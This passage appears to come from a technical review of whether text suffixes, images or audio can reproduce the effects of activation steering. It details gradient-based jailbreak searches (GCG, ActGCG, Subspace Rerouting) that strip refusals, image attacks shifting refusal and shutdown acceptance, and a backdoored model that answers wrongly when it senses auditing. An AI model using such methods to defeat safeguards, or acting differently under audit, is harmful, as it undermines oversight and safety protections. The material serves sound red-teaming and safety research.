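Mishra and colleagues also tried an automatic prompt optimiser. It mostly produced prompts that asked the model to repeat part of the steered answer, and in their published example the model refused. When they told Llama-3.2-1B to copy a steered answer word for word, it did so, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Copying reveals nothing new to an attacker, as they note, but it shows that a model can write the same text from different activations. Their claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour therefore goes further than their proof, which concerns only the activations.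 Their more cautious conclusion, that successful steering alone does not show that a text attack exists, is sound.

### What rounding changes

Mishra and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, although their test with 4-bit weights gave similar results. The theorems assume that the weights start from a continuous distribution and that each training step is a smooth map on real numbers, but even an unquantised model rounds every number. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, acknowledges that a guarantee of this kind does not cover training with rounded numbers. As with Jiang and Haghtalab's results, a statement about almost all weights may fail for every setting of the weights that a computer can store.

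Rounding can also merge the activations of different prompts. Von Strauss derives a condition under which this cannot happen. If the closest two activations in a set are a distance $m$ apart, rounding each of their $d$ entries to multiples of $\delta$ keeps all the activations distinct whenever

$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}$$

For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 entries and the minimum distance of 0.620 given above, rounding with any spacing below about 0.0097 keeps the activations of those prompts distinct. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a few with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they compressed the weights to 4 bits, but compressing weights changes the function the model computes and does not round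 its activations to a coarse grid.

Two different long prompts can produce the same activation even at higher precision. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final activation less and less as the sequence grows, if position information fades with distance. The activations with and without the repeated token may always differ in exact arithmetic, but the difference eventually becomes too small to store. The paper links this to errors in Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. When asked for the last element of a long row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at around 300 elements.

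Long enough prompts cannot all produce different activations. An activation with 2,048 entries of 16 bits each can take at most $2^{32{,}768}$ values. Nikolaou and colleagues list a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, so each token supplies at most 16.97 bits. Beyond about 1,930 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, and many current models accept far longer prompts.

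The original counting argument therefore doesn't work for a real computer. With unlimited precision, there are too few prompts to reach most activations, but with 16-bit numbers, there are more long prompts than possible activations. Counting alone therefore can't show that a particular rounded activation is unreachable. Text may still fail to reach some stored activations, since natural activations may occupy only a small part of the space.

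### How many numbers have to match

Counting is more useful for comparing how much a prompt has to specify. Suppose a target requires each of 2,048 coordinates to fall into one of ten ranges. There are $10^{2048}$ combinations, and selecting one takes

$$2048\log_2 10\approx6{,}803\text{ bits}$$

At 16.97 bits per token, it takes prompts of at least 401 tokens to have enough distinct prompts for all of the roughly $2^{6803}$ combinations of ranges. With 20 tokens, at most $2^{339}$ combinations have a prompt. A length of 401 tokens is not especially long, but ten ranges per coordinate is far from an exact match. Each further decimal digit of precision adds about another 401 tokens, so no finite length is enough to match every target exactly.

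Now suppose that only ten directions matter for the behaviour. Selecting one of ten ranges in each takes

$$10\log_2 10\approx33.2\text{ bits}$$

Two tokens supply 33.9 bits, so there are just enough two-token prompts to match ten directions at one position. Matching ten directions at 20 positions would take at least 40 tokens, and matching all 2,048 coordinates at those positions would take more than 8,000.

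These lengths are necessary but may not be sufficient. Two-token prompts outnumber the combinations of ten ranges by about 1.6 to 1, but if they landed at random, about 19 percent of the combinations would still have no prompt. Real activations could be much less evenly spread. For example, if the activations along all ten directions always rose and fell together, text could reach only ten combinations, however long the prompt. Finding a suitable prompt is also difficult. Fort's search over real tokens in Pythia-70M used about eight bits of input for each bit of output it controlled, so an attacker might need several times the minimum length.

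The number ten is only an illustration, but behaviour can depend on very few directions. Removing a single direction is often enough to stop a chat model from refusing. A prompt might not need to reproduce the steering vector's effect on the activations. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), large families of different steering interventions produce indistinguishable behaviour, so an attacker using text could aim for any activation that has the desired effect, including ones far from the original target.

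## Can a text prompt come close enough to have the same effect?

A text prompt can come close enough to make small models answer in German. Akar found strings of 20 ordinary tokens that worked about as often as the steering vector they imitate. The results for refusal are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, similar strings stopped most refusals, but they produced harmful replies only about half as often as the vector did. Nothing suggests that any of these strings reproduced the steered activations exactly.

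### Searching over tokens

Gradient descent doesn't work directly on text, because a small step away from a token's embedding produces a vector that doesn't match any token. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in 2023, uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try. It appends a suffix of placeholder tokens to the user's prompt and improves the suffix one token at a time.

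Suppose the token now at position $i$ of the suffix has the embedding $e_a$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Swapping in a token with the embedding $e_b$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx(e_b-e_a)^\top g_i$$

One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. GCG keeps the $k$ most promising tokens for each position. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and two embeddings can be far apart, so the algorithm also tests candidates directly. It creates a batch of suffixes, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's list. It runs the model on all of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from that suffix.

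Akar used $k=256$, batches of 512 and 250 steps, so each search tested about 128,000 suffixes. With vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, there are over $10^{100}$ suffixes of length 20. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable suffix exists.

In the original method, the loss is the cross-entropy of a target string, typically the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is how to". A model can produce the opening and still not comply. *Subspace Rerouting*, a forum post by the developer of a related method, describes a search on Gemma-2-2B that took about an hour and a half. The model began with the target string but then returned to a harmless reply.

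### Activations as the target

Akar's method, ActGCG, keeps this search but replaces the target string with target activations. As with soft tokens, the loss is the squared distance to the steered activations, summed over four layers and the positions of the chat template's closing tokens. Akar chose these positions because they are the same for every prompt and come immediately before the reply, whereas the reply varies from run to run.

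The search requires the model's weights, but its result is text. At strength 2.0, these suffixes produced German answers to 26 of 30 English prompts on Gemma-2-2B (86.7 percent), 29 of 30 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and all 30 on Llama-3.2-3B. The steering vector reached 90 percent on Gemma-2-2B.

For comparison, Akar ran the original search with a German sentence meaning "Here is my answer in German:" as its target. The search succeeded on 11 of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B (36.7 percent) and 25 of 30 on Qwen3-1.7B (83.3 percent). Akar tried only one target sentence, and another might have worked better.

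The closest earlier method is Subspace Rerouting, which Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) introduced in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*. One version imitates steering along a refusal direction $r$ of length one. If $h_*$ is the original activation at the last token, steering with coefficient $a$ multiplies its component along $r$ by $1+a$. The method therefore looks for a suffix whose activation $h$ makes

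$$\big|(1+a)\,r^\top h_*-r^\top h\big|^2$$

small, summed over a few layers. A second term penalises changes in all other directions, but Winninger and colleagues found that it contributed little.

Akar tested a form of the loss taken from their published code, which uses the cosine between the activation and the steering vector. On Gemma-2-2B, it produced German answers for 40.0 percent of prompts when computed at only the last position, as in the original code, and 53.3 percent when computed at all the template positions. The choice of positions therefore explains some of the gap to ActGCG's 86.7 percent. The rest may arise because the cosine constrains the activation less than the squared distance does. The cosine is a single number for each layer and position, so a suffix can score well while changing much else in the activation, whereas the squared distance penalises every departure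 from the target.

Akar also started the search from the words "Please answer in German" instead of placeholders. The final rates were the same as with placeholders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and slightly lower for the two Qwen3 models. Akar reports only the rates after the search, so we can't tell whether the search improved on the plain request or made it worse.

The samples are also small. A result of 26 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate between about 70 and 95 percent, and most of Akar's runs used a single random seed.

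### Refusal and the two judges

For refusal, Akar used 22 harmful requests from 22 categories and scored every reply in two ways. The phrase check counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of common refusal phrases. The harm classifier, a language model from the HarmBench project, decides whether the reply actually provides what the harmful request asked for. On Gemma-2-2B, the results at steering strength 1.0 were:

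| Method | Harm classifier | Phrase check |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| ActGCG | 27.3% | 90.9% |
| Target string | 13.6% | 36.4% |
| Subspace Rerouting, last position | 4.5% | 100% |
| Subspace Rerouting, template positions | 22.7% | 100% |

Without any suffix, between 4.5 and 13.6 percent of replies counted as harmful, depending on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, ActGCG reached 40.9 percent by the harm classifier and 90.9 percent by the phrase check, compared with 50.0 and 100 percent for the target string.

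The two judges differ so much because a model can stop refusing without helping. Winninger and colleagues report that, under Subspace Rerouting, Gemma often turned the conversation towards something harmless, and that some models began to discuss bombs but ended up writing a Python class named "Bomb". The phrase check counts such replies as successes.

A phrase check can also give high scores when there is no attack. Mishra and colleagues applied one to replies to 572 harmful requests, and 47.7 percent of Gemma-3-1B's replies passed without any attack. Some of these replies may have been harmful, but others may have been refusals in words that the check's phrase list did not include.

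Akar suggests that the refusal vector may itself have more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with giving harmful answers. Only half of the replies the vector produced were harmful, which fits this explanation.

The suffix can succeed more often than the vector, although Akar treats the vector's success rate as a ceiling. By the phrase check, the suffix succeeded on 20 of 22 requests and the vector on 18. A suffix that misses the target activation may produce a different one that happens to work better. By the harm classifier, the suffix succeeded on only 6 requests and the vector on 11, although 6 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate between about 13 and 48 percent.

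Part of the shortfall comes from stopping the search early. Doubling the search to 500 steps raised the harm classifier's rate from 27.3 to 31.8 percent on Gemma-2-2B and from 40.9 to 54.5 percent on Qwen3-1.7B.

Papers are also hard to compare because they judge success differently. Winninger and colleagues report success rates of 40 to 95 percent across four small models for the steering version of their method, including 54 percent on Gemma-2-2B. They judged success using a list of refusal words, a language model and a manual check of ambiguous replies. When Akar scored their outputs with the HarmBench classifier, the rates were substantially lower.

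Another version of Subspace Rerouting uses a probe, a simple linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by their activations. The search looks for a suffix that makes the probe classify a harmful request as harmless. Judged the same way, this version succeeded on 80 to 91 percent of requests, and three tokens were enough on Llama-3.2-1B. The probe's direction nearly coincides with the refusal direction, so the two versions should perform similarly. Winninger and colleagues suspect that the steering version did worse because they chose a poor loss for it. If so, the low success rates of text attacks may be partly due to how researchers write the objective.

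### Matching one layer is not enough

Winninger and colleagues also tested how many layers the search has to target, using the probe version and three-token suffixes on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers.

| Target layers | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 5 and 14 | 54% |
| 5, 10 and 14 | 100% |

When layer 5 was the only target, the activation crossed to the harmless side at that layer but moved back over the following layers, and the model refused. Matching the streams at one layer reproduces everything above it only if they match at every position, and the suffix only moved the last position across a boundary. The harmful request was still represented at earlier positions, and attention in later layers could probably carry it back to the last position.

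The effect of steering edits fades in a similar way. Winninger and colleagues compared suffixes with direct edits at layers 5, 8, 10 and 14 on 60 harmful requests. The edited activations drifted back towards refusal between edits. The activations from suffix runs stayed on the accepting side throughout, including at layers the search had not targeted. They were also distributed more like those from ordinary runs, whereas the edited activations formed a separate cluster.

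The comparison favours the suffixes in two ways. The direct edits used $a=-2$, which reverses the refusal component, while the target for the suffixes was $a=-3$, which reverses it and doubles its size. The experiment also included only suffixes that had already succeeded. Even so, the results suggest that text can reproduce a steering vector's effect along the relevant direction without putting the model into the unusual states that direct editing creates.

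Winninger and colleagues propose using the search to test steering vectors. If the search quickly finds a suffix with the same effect as the vector, the model can probably produce the behaviour naturally. Getting stuck would suggest that it can't, although the cause could also be a weak optimiser.

### One suffix for many prompts and models

Searching separately for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Akar also optimised single suffixes to work on many prompts at once. The loss is the sum of the losses on the individual prompts, and each token swap depends on the summed gradients. Akar used 20 training prompts for the German suffixes and 22 for the refusal suffixes, then tried the suffixes on new prompts and on related models.

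| Suffix found on | Measure | Training prompts | New prompts | Smaller or similar model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | German | 90.0% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | German | 95.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | German | 95.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful reply | 45.5% | 31.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful reply | 45.5% | 59.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
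| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful reply | 36.4% | 36.4% | 4.5% | not tested |

The suffixes carried over well to new prompts. In a second refusal experiment, suffixes trained on prompts from only four categories also worked 30 to 50 percent of the time on requests from four other categories.

On Gemma-2-2B, the shared suffix produced harmful replies to 10 of 22 training prompts, compared with 6 of 22 for suffixes tailored to each prompt. A perfect search would match the targets at least as closely with tailored suffixes as with a shared one, because it could choose the shared suffix for every prompt. So either the individual searches stopped at poor solutions, or a smaller distance to the target doesn't reliably mean more harmful replies.

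Anyone attacking a model whose weights are secret has to search for a suffix on a different model, so the suffix needs to transfer. For refusal, Akar found mostly poor transfer, even within a model family. The main exception was from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 31.8 percent. But Winninger and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 12 percent of harmful requests without any suffix, and they suspected that almost any disturbance might break its refusals. The suffix may therefore have worked on that model without transferring any specific effect.

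Optimised suffixes usually look like gibberish. To get readable ones, Akar stopped the shared search halfway, asked a larger language model to rewrite the suffix as coherent text of the same length, and resumed the search from there. For German, rewriting with GPT-5.5 raised the success rate on new prompts for Gemma-2-2B from 73.3 to 96.7 percent. The resulting suffix also worked on all 30 test prompts in Gemma-2-9B, where the version without rewriting had worked on 5 percent of the training prompts.

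The second half of the search, after the rewrite, matters. When Akar asked for the rewrite only at the end, the rate on Gemma-2-2B was 70.0 percent with GPT-5.5 doing the rewriting and zero with Llama-3.1-8B. When the rewrite came in the middle, the rate with Llama-3.1-8B was 83.3 percent.

The rewritten suffixes worked better, even though their final distance to the target activations was about the same as without rewriting. Readable words probably have similar effects in different models, whereas the effect of gibberish depends on the details of one model's weights. The readable suffix may also amount to a request for an answer in German, which would make it an ordinary prompt that took a lot of computation to find.

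Rewriting did not help in the same way with refusal. On Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5.5's rewrite left the harmful-reply rates unchanged in the 22-category experiment. In the four-category experiment, it reduced them from 45 to 10 percent on training prompts and from 30 to 15 percent on new ones. These models' training can lead them to reject a plain request to stop refusing, unlike a plain request for German.

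### Turning a suffix back into a vector

Akar also tried the reverse conversion, from suffix to steering vector. For each of the 30 German prompts on Gemma-2-2B, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it to get a new steering vector at the template positions. Adding this vector to a run without the suffix should bring back the German answer.

| Strength | Vector from the prompt's own suffix | Average over 30 prompts |
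|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 2.0 | 63.3% | 80.0% |

The recovered vectors work less often than the suffixes, which succeeded 86.7 percent of the time. At strength 1.0, a prompt's own vector doesn't recreate the suffix's effect as closely as one might expect. One reason is that edits at an early layer carry forward through the residual stream, so adding the full difference again at the next chosen layer overshoots. But doubling the strength improved the results, so overshooting can't be the main problem.

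More likely, part of the suffix's effect bypasses the template positions. While the model writes its reply, each new token can attend directly to the suffix, which is impossible once the suffix is removed. If so, matching activations at the template positions reproduces only part of a successful suffix's effect.

The average probably works better because it removes changes specific to one prompt and keeps what the suffixes have in common.

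### Soft tokens and their nearest words

Any suffix of real tokens is also a permitted soft suffix, so the best soft suffix must come at least as close to the target activations as the best text. Akar's soft suffixes did reach lower losses, and the thesis treats them as an upper bound on what the objective can achieve. This holds for the distance, but the German success rates don't follow it:

| Model and strength | Soft tokens | Real tokens |
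|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1.0 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.0 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.0 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.0 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

On Qwen3-1.7B at strength 2.0, real tokens did much better, because the soft suffixes often led to empty answers.

A simple explanation is that the search over real tokens covers only part of the distance to its target. If it gets halfway, aiming for strength 2.0 gives an effect of about 1.0, while aiming for 1.0 gives only 0.5. Soft tokens get closer, so a target that is too strong harms their results more. Measuring how much of the distance along the steering vector each suffix covers would test this, but Akar doesn't report it. Numerical precision may matter too. Running Gemma-2-2B with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the rate for real tokens at strength 1.0 from 53.3 to 70.0 percent, but Akar notes that changing the random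 seed produces differences of this size.

When Akar rounded soft tokens to the nearest real ones, the resulting suffixes produced no German answers. On the same prompts, the search over real tokens found suffixes that worked most of the time, so effective text existed but rounding failed to find it.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest words reveal about a soft prompt. They trained soft prompts to make GPT-2 perform a classification task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, while also keeping the prompt close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. If $p$ is a soft prompt of $m$ vectors, $\ell(p)$ is its loss on the task and $E(w)$ contains the embeddings of the chosen text $w$, they minimised

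$$\ell(p)+\frac{\gamma}{m}\,\|p-E(w)\|^2$$

with $\gamma=0.01$ in the main experiments. They tried 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences, on five datasets. The rounded prompts generally matched the chosen text almost word for word, with an average overlap of about 94 percent or more on four datasets and 86 percent on the fifth. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percent or less relative to unrestricted soft prompts. One prompt that rated film reviews rounded to a line of computer code. Prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text.

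Many vectors share the same nearest token, and they can have very different effects after many layers. Akar chose the nearest token by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a soft token ten times as long as any embedding rounds to the same token as a short one pointing in the same direction. Khashabi and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2, but with only four tokens, they struggled to match the chosen text without losing accuracy. They tested only GPT-2 models on classification.

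The words nearest to a soft prompt can be unrelated to what it does, so reading them is a risky way to inspect it. Khashabi and colleagues describe a developer who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but it rounds to a harmless description, which the developer shows to customers.

### Fluent text that activates a chosen feature

An attacker or a safety researcher may want to raise the activation along one direction instead of matching a whole target. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well fluent text can do this. Its targets came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many directions, called features, that ideally each stand for one concept. The paper used 205 features in Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model, ranging from single words to the topic of a whole passage.

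Their starting point was Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), a version of GCG that also rewards predictable text. For a text $s$ of $n$ tokens, it maximises

$$f(s)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where $f(s)$ is the strength of the feature, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, and $\lambda$ determines how much fluency counts. Graham and colleagues added two variants. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 steps, much like Akar's rewriting step. In the other, a second language model fills in the tokens that contribute least to the feature.

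Among texts within a set range of predictability, those found by plain EPO activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's attempts for 97 percent of features, even though GPT-4o had a description of the feature and examples. They also beat the strongest examples from a large collection of training text for 95 percent of features. So text can push activations further along a single direction than ordinary writing usually does. Each of the two variants beat plain EPO on more than half the features.

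The fluency requirement allowed some strange sentences. In a separate task, the search had to make a model describe a politician's healthcare plan as "rash". It succeeded in a way its designers had not intended, by inserting words about shingles and fever to suggest the medical meaning of "rash".

The benchmark also includes models with hidden triggers. Graham and colleagues trained some models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for text that raised the probability of wrong answers. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 percent of attempts. It never recovered a longer one, because a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal from a partly correct password.

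Another model answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for text that produced the wrong answers never recovered anything resembling the real trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations and used the probe's direction as the target instead. The resulting text produced wrong answers nearly 100 percent of the time. This agrees with Akar's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, where activation targets worked better than a target string. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method can't find one that is completely unknown.

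### Why the theorems and the experiments agree

Akar concludes that a steering vector's behaviour is "reachable from the input". Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activation. Both can be true, because the theorem rules out only an exact match, and a prompt can make the model answer in German without one. ActGCG starts far from its target, makes most of its progress in the first 100 steps and then levels off. By that point, the model often answers in German.

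The theorems also cover steering that continues at every token of the reply. Text that imitates steering only at the template positions may not match the effect of continued steering over a long answer, but nobody has measured this.

A suffix's closeness to its target also does not reliably predict the model's behaviour. Akar reports that the losses for German and refusal looked similar although their success rates were very different, and that a suffix could match its target closely without producing a harmful reply. The rewritten German suffixes worked better without getting closer to their target.

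It isn't clear how widely these results apply. Akar tested two behaviours, used 22 to 60 prompts per experiment, and optimised suffixes only on models with at most 4 billion parameters. Subspace Rerouting's developer lacked the computing power to go beyond 3 billion parameters and warns that the approach may not work on larger models.

Mishra and colleagues found a case in which steering usually worked but a text attack failed. Their text attack forces the reply to begin with a word that usually opens a compliant answer, which requires an interface that lets the user start the model's reply. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the success rate, measured by the phrase check, from 3.8 to 92.8 percent, close to the 99.0 percent for steering. On a version of the model trained further to resist disturbances in its activations, the text attack never succeeded, while steering still worked on 91.0 percent of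 requests. However, a fixed opening word is a much weaker attack than an optimised suffix, and no one has tried ActGCG on that model.

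## What can images and audio reach?

An optimised image can shift the choices of a small vision-language model about as far as a steering vector does. Faint noise mixed into a recording can make an audio model transcribe a command that nobody spoke. But images and sounds give an attacker less freedom than soft tokens, because the language model receives only the vectors that an encoder computes from a valid file. We know much less about how closely these inputs can reproduce a chosen target activation, since for most experiments researchers reported only how the model behaved.

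### From pixels and sound to vectors

Recent vision-language models usually combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model, as *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in many of the experiments, is a simple example. It scales each picture to 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, giving 338,688 numbers between 0 and 1. Its encoder, a transformer called CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the picture into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. Its connector, a small MLP called a projector, converts each patch vector into one with as many entries as a token embedding.

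These 576 vectors occupy positions in the prompt alongside the text embeddings, and the language model applies the same layers to both. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) therefore treats image inputs as soft prompts. The connector can be as simple as a linear map. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) found that such a map, from an image encoder's output to soft prompts, lets a language model describe pictures without any change to its weights.

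Sound takes a similar path. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio. In this model, a fixed program first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a record of the energy in each frequency band over time. The encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors for the language model. Other systems pass on only a transcript of the speech, or convert the sound into discrete tokens, so each position again has a finite number of possible vectors.

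In LLaVA, pictures can't produce every combination of soft tokens. The model represents a picture as 576 vectors of 4,096 entries each. That is about 2.36 million numbers, seven times as many as the picture has colour values, and a smooth map from a smaller space cannot fill a larger one. Idefics2-8B, another open model, compresses a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into only 64 vectors. The picture has 442,368 colour values and the vectors have 262,144 entries, so counting alone doesn't rule out any combination, although the trained encoder may still produce only a small fraction of them.

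A stored picture normally has 256 levels for each colour value so, as with text, the number of possible pictures is finite and almost no target can be reached exactly. The set of pictures is much larger, though, since a picture in LLaVA can carry up to 2.7 million bits, while 20 tokens of text carry about 300.

The picture's position also matters. The user's question and the closing tokens of the chat template often come after it, so Jiang and Haghtalab's bound for fixed positions limits how far the picture can move the activations at those tokens.

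### How far a small perturbation moves an activation

Sometimes the attacker has to start from a particular picture and change it only slightly. Let $x$ be the picture, $\delta$ the change and $F(x)$ the activation at some layer and position. For small changes,

$$F(x+\delta)\approx F(x)+J\delta$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of every activation entry with respect to every colour value. Its singular value decomposition is

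$$J=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

A change of size 1 in the direction $v_i$ moves the activation by $\sigma_i$ in the direction $u_i$. If the attacker may choose any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, the permitted changes form a ball, and $J$ turns that ball into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths $\varepsilon\sigma_i$. The smallest perturbation that moves the activation by a chosen amount $t$ satisfies

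$$\|\delta\|^2=\sum_i\frac{(u_i^\top t)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

provided that $t$ has no part in a direction where $\sigma_i=0$. Small singular values make a target expensive, because the formula divides by them.

For example, suppose that a picture has two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and that the activation has two entries, with

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\0.01&-0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are about 14.1 and 0.0141. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the ellipse extends 1.41 in the first direction and 0.00141 in the second. To raise the first entry by 1, the attacker brightens both pixels by 0.05, which is hard to notice. To raise the second entry by 1, the attacker would have to brighten one pixel by 50 and darken the other by 50. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so even a white pixel next to a black one changes that entry by 0.01.

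If the attacker wants to raise both entries by 1, the closest attainable activation is about 0.99 away from the target. The attack still succeeds completely if the model's behaviour depends only on the first entry.

Most image attacks limit the change to each colour value separately, instead of limiting $\|\delta\|$. The permitted changes then form a cube, which $J$ turns into a stretched box. Because a picture has so many values, even a limit of 0.01 per value allows $\|\delta\|$ to reach 5.8 in LLaVA. The linear approximation may no longer hold over that distance, and an optimiser has to recompute the gradient as it goes.

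We have some evidence about the singular values of individual layers in real models, but none for the whole path from pixels to activations. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined linear layers outside attention and found that the largest singular value exceeded 10 in 46 of 245 layers in Qwen2.5-VL, 40 of 206 in LLaVA-1.5 and 25 of 221 in Gemma 3. Each of these layers can magnify some changes more than tenfold. We can't multiply these values to find how much the whole path magnifies a change, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks.

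Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, measured the Jacobians of 26 image encoders. They summarise each one by its effective rank, for which the usual definition is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If $n$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $n$. In the two-pixel example it is about 1.008, since nearly all the sensitivity lies in one direction. CLIP ViT-L/14 had an effective rank of 18.7, and the 26 encoders ranged from 14.1 to 29.9. The effective rank cannot exceed the number of directions a probe tests, so these small values don't count all the directions an attacker could use in networks with hundreds of thousands of inputs. The measurements also cover only the encoder, not the projector or the language model that follow it.

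### From matching another image to matching a steering vector

Researchers were matching internal representations before vision-language models existed. In 2016, Sabour and colleagues changed a source image slightly so that an image classifier represented it like a different image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives their objective as

$$\min_{I}\ \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta$$

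Here $I_s$ is the source image, $I_g$ the image to imitate, $\phi_k$ the representation at layer $k$, and $\delta$ the largest change allowed at any pixel. When Sabour et al. converted the new representations back into pictures, the results resembled $I_g$, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) allowed the target to be any vector at the chosen layer. In 2023, Carlini et al. and Qi et al. used optimised images to change the behaviour of aligned models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests.

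When the target activation comes from another image, that image produces it exactly, so only the limit on pixel changes can keep an attacker from reaching it. A steered activation may not be produced by any image, but *VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) still uses steered activations as targets. It adds the steering vector to the activations for a baseline picture and, like Akar, minimises the squared distance to the result, summed over several prompts and layers with a weight for each layer. The activations come from the last token or the last few tokens before positive and negative answers diverge. Pixels may take any valid value because the picture doesn't need to resemble anything.

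A single picture has to work for all prompts. Phute and Balakrishnan test it on questions with two possible answers and report the probability of one answer as a percentage of the combined probability of both. In the scores below, "shutdown" means accepting a request to shut down.

| Behaviour and model | No steering | Vector, lowering | Image, lowering | Vector, raising | Image, raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
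| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 33.4 | 41.7 | 93.4 | 83.1 |
| Refusal, Idefics2 | 52.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 | 81.7 | 94.0 |
| Shutdown, LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Shutdown, Idefics2 | 45.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Sycophancy, LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 72.6 | 69.8 |
| Sycophancy, Idefics2 | 75.5 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

The images match the vectors fairly well, and on Idefics2 they change refusal more than the vector does. Neither method raises sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) by much. The scores measure only the model's choice between two given answers, so a lower refusal score doesn't show that the model would write a harmful reply.

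The follow-up paper, *VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025), optimised one picture for both models. This picture lowered the refusal score to 35.3 on LLaVA and 29.0 on Idefics2. It had a larger effect on LLaVA than the picture made for LLaVA alone, although the joint search also used a different optimiser. Akar's shared refusal suffix similarly did better than the tailored ones on Gemma-2-2B. Neither *VISOR++* nor its predecessor reports how far the activations remained from their targets.

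Phute and Balakrishnan also found that their images barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad text exam. But MMLU questions don't require a picture, so this test can't show whether the optimisation damages a model's use of images.

Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, had to preserve the picture. They wanted to protect people in photographs by changing the pixels slightly, so that models would refuse to state their age, race or other physical attributes and would leave these out of descriptions. If $\Delta h$ is the change in an activation caused by the perturbation and $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, their loss for each behaviour has the form

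$$-\cos(\Delta h,v)+\lambda\,\big\|\Delta h-(\Delta h^\top\hat v)\,\hat v\big\|^2$$

averaged over the chosen positions and summed over layers. The first term rewards movement in the right direction, and the second penalises movement in every other direction. Neither rewards the size of the movement. Shrinking $\Delta h$ without turning it leaves the cosine unchanged and reduces the penalty, so a low loss doesn't mean that the activation has moved as far as the steering vector would move it.

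The perturbations still changed how often the models refused direct questions about a person's attributes:

| Model | Original photo | Pixelated photo | Steering vector | PrivMark photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.8% | 2.8% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% | 10.8% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 53.7% | 68.9% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

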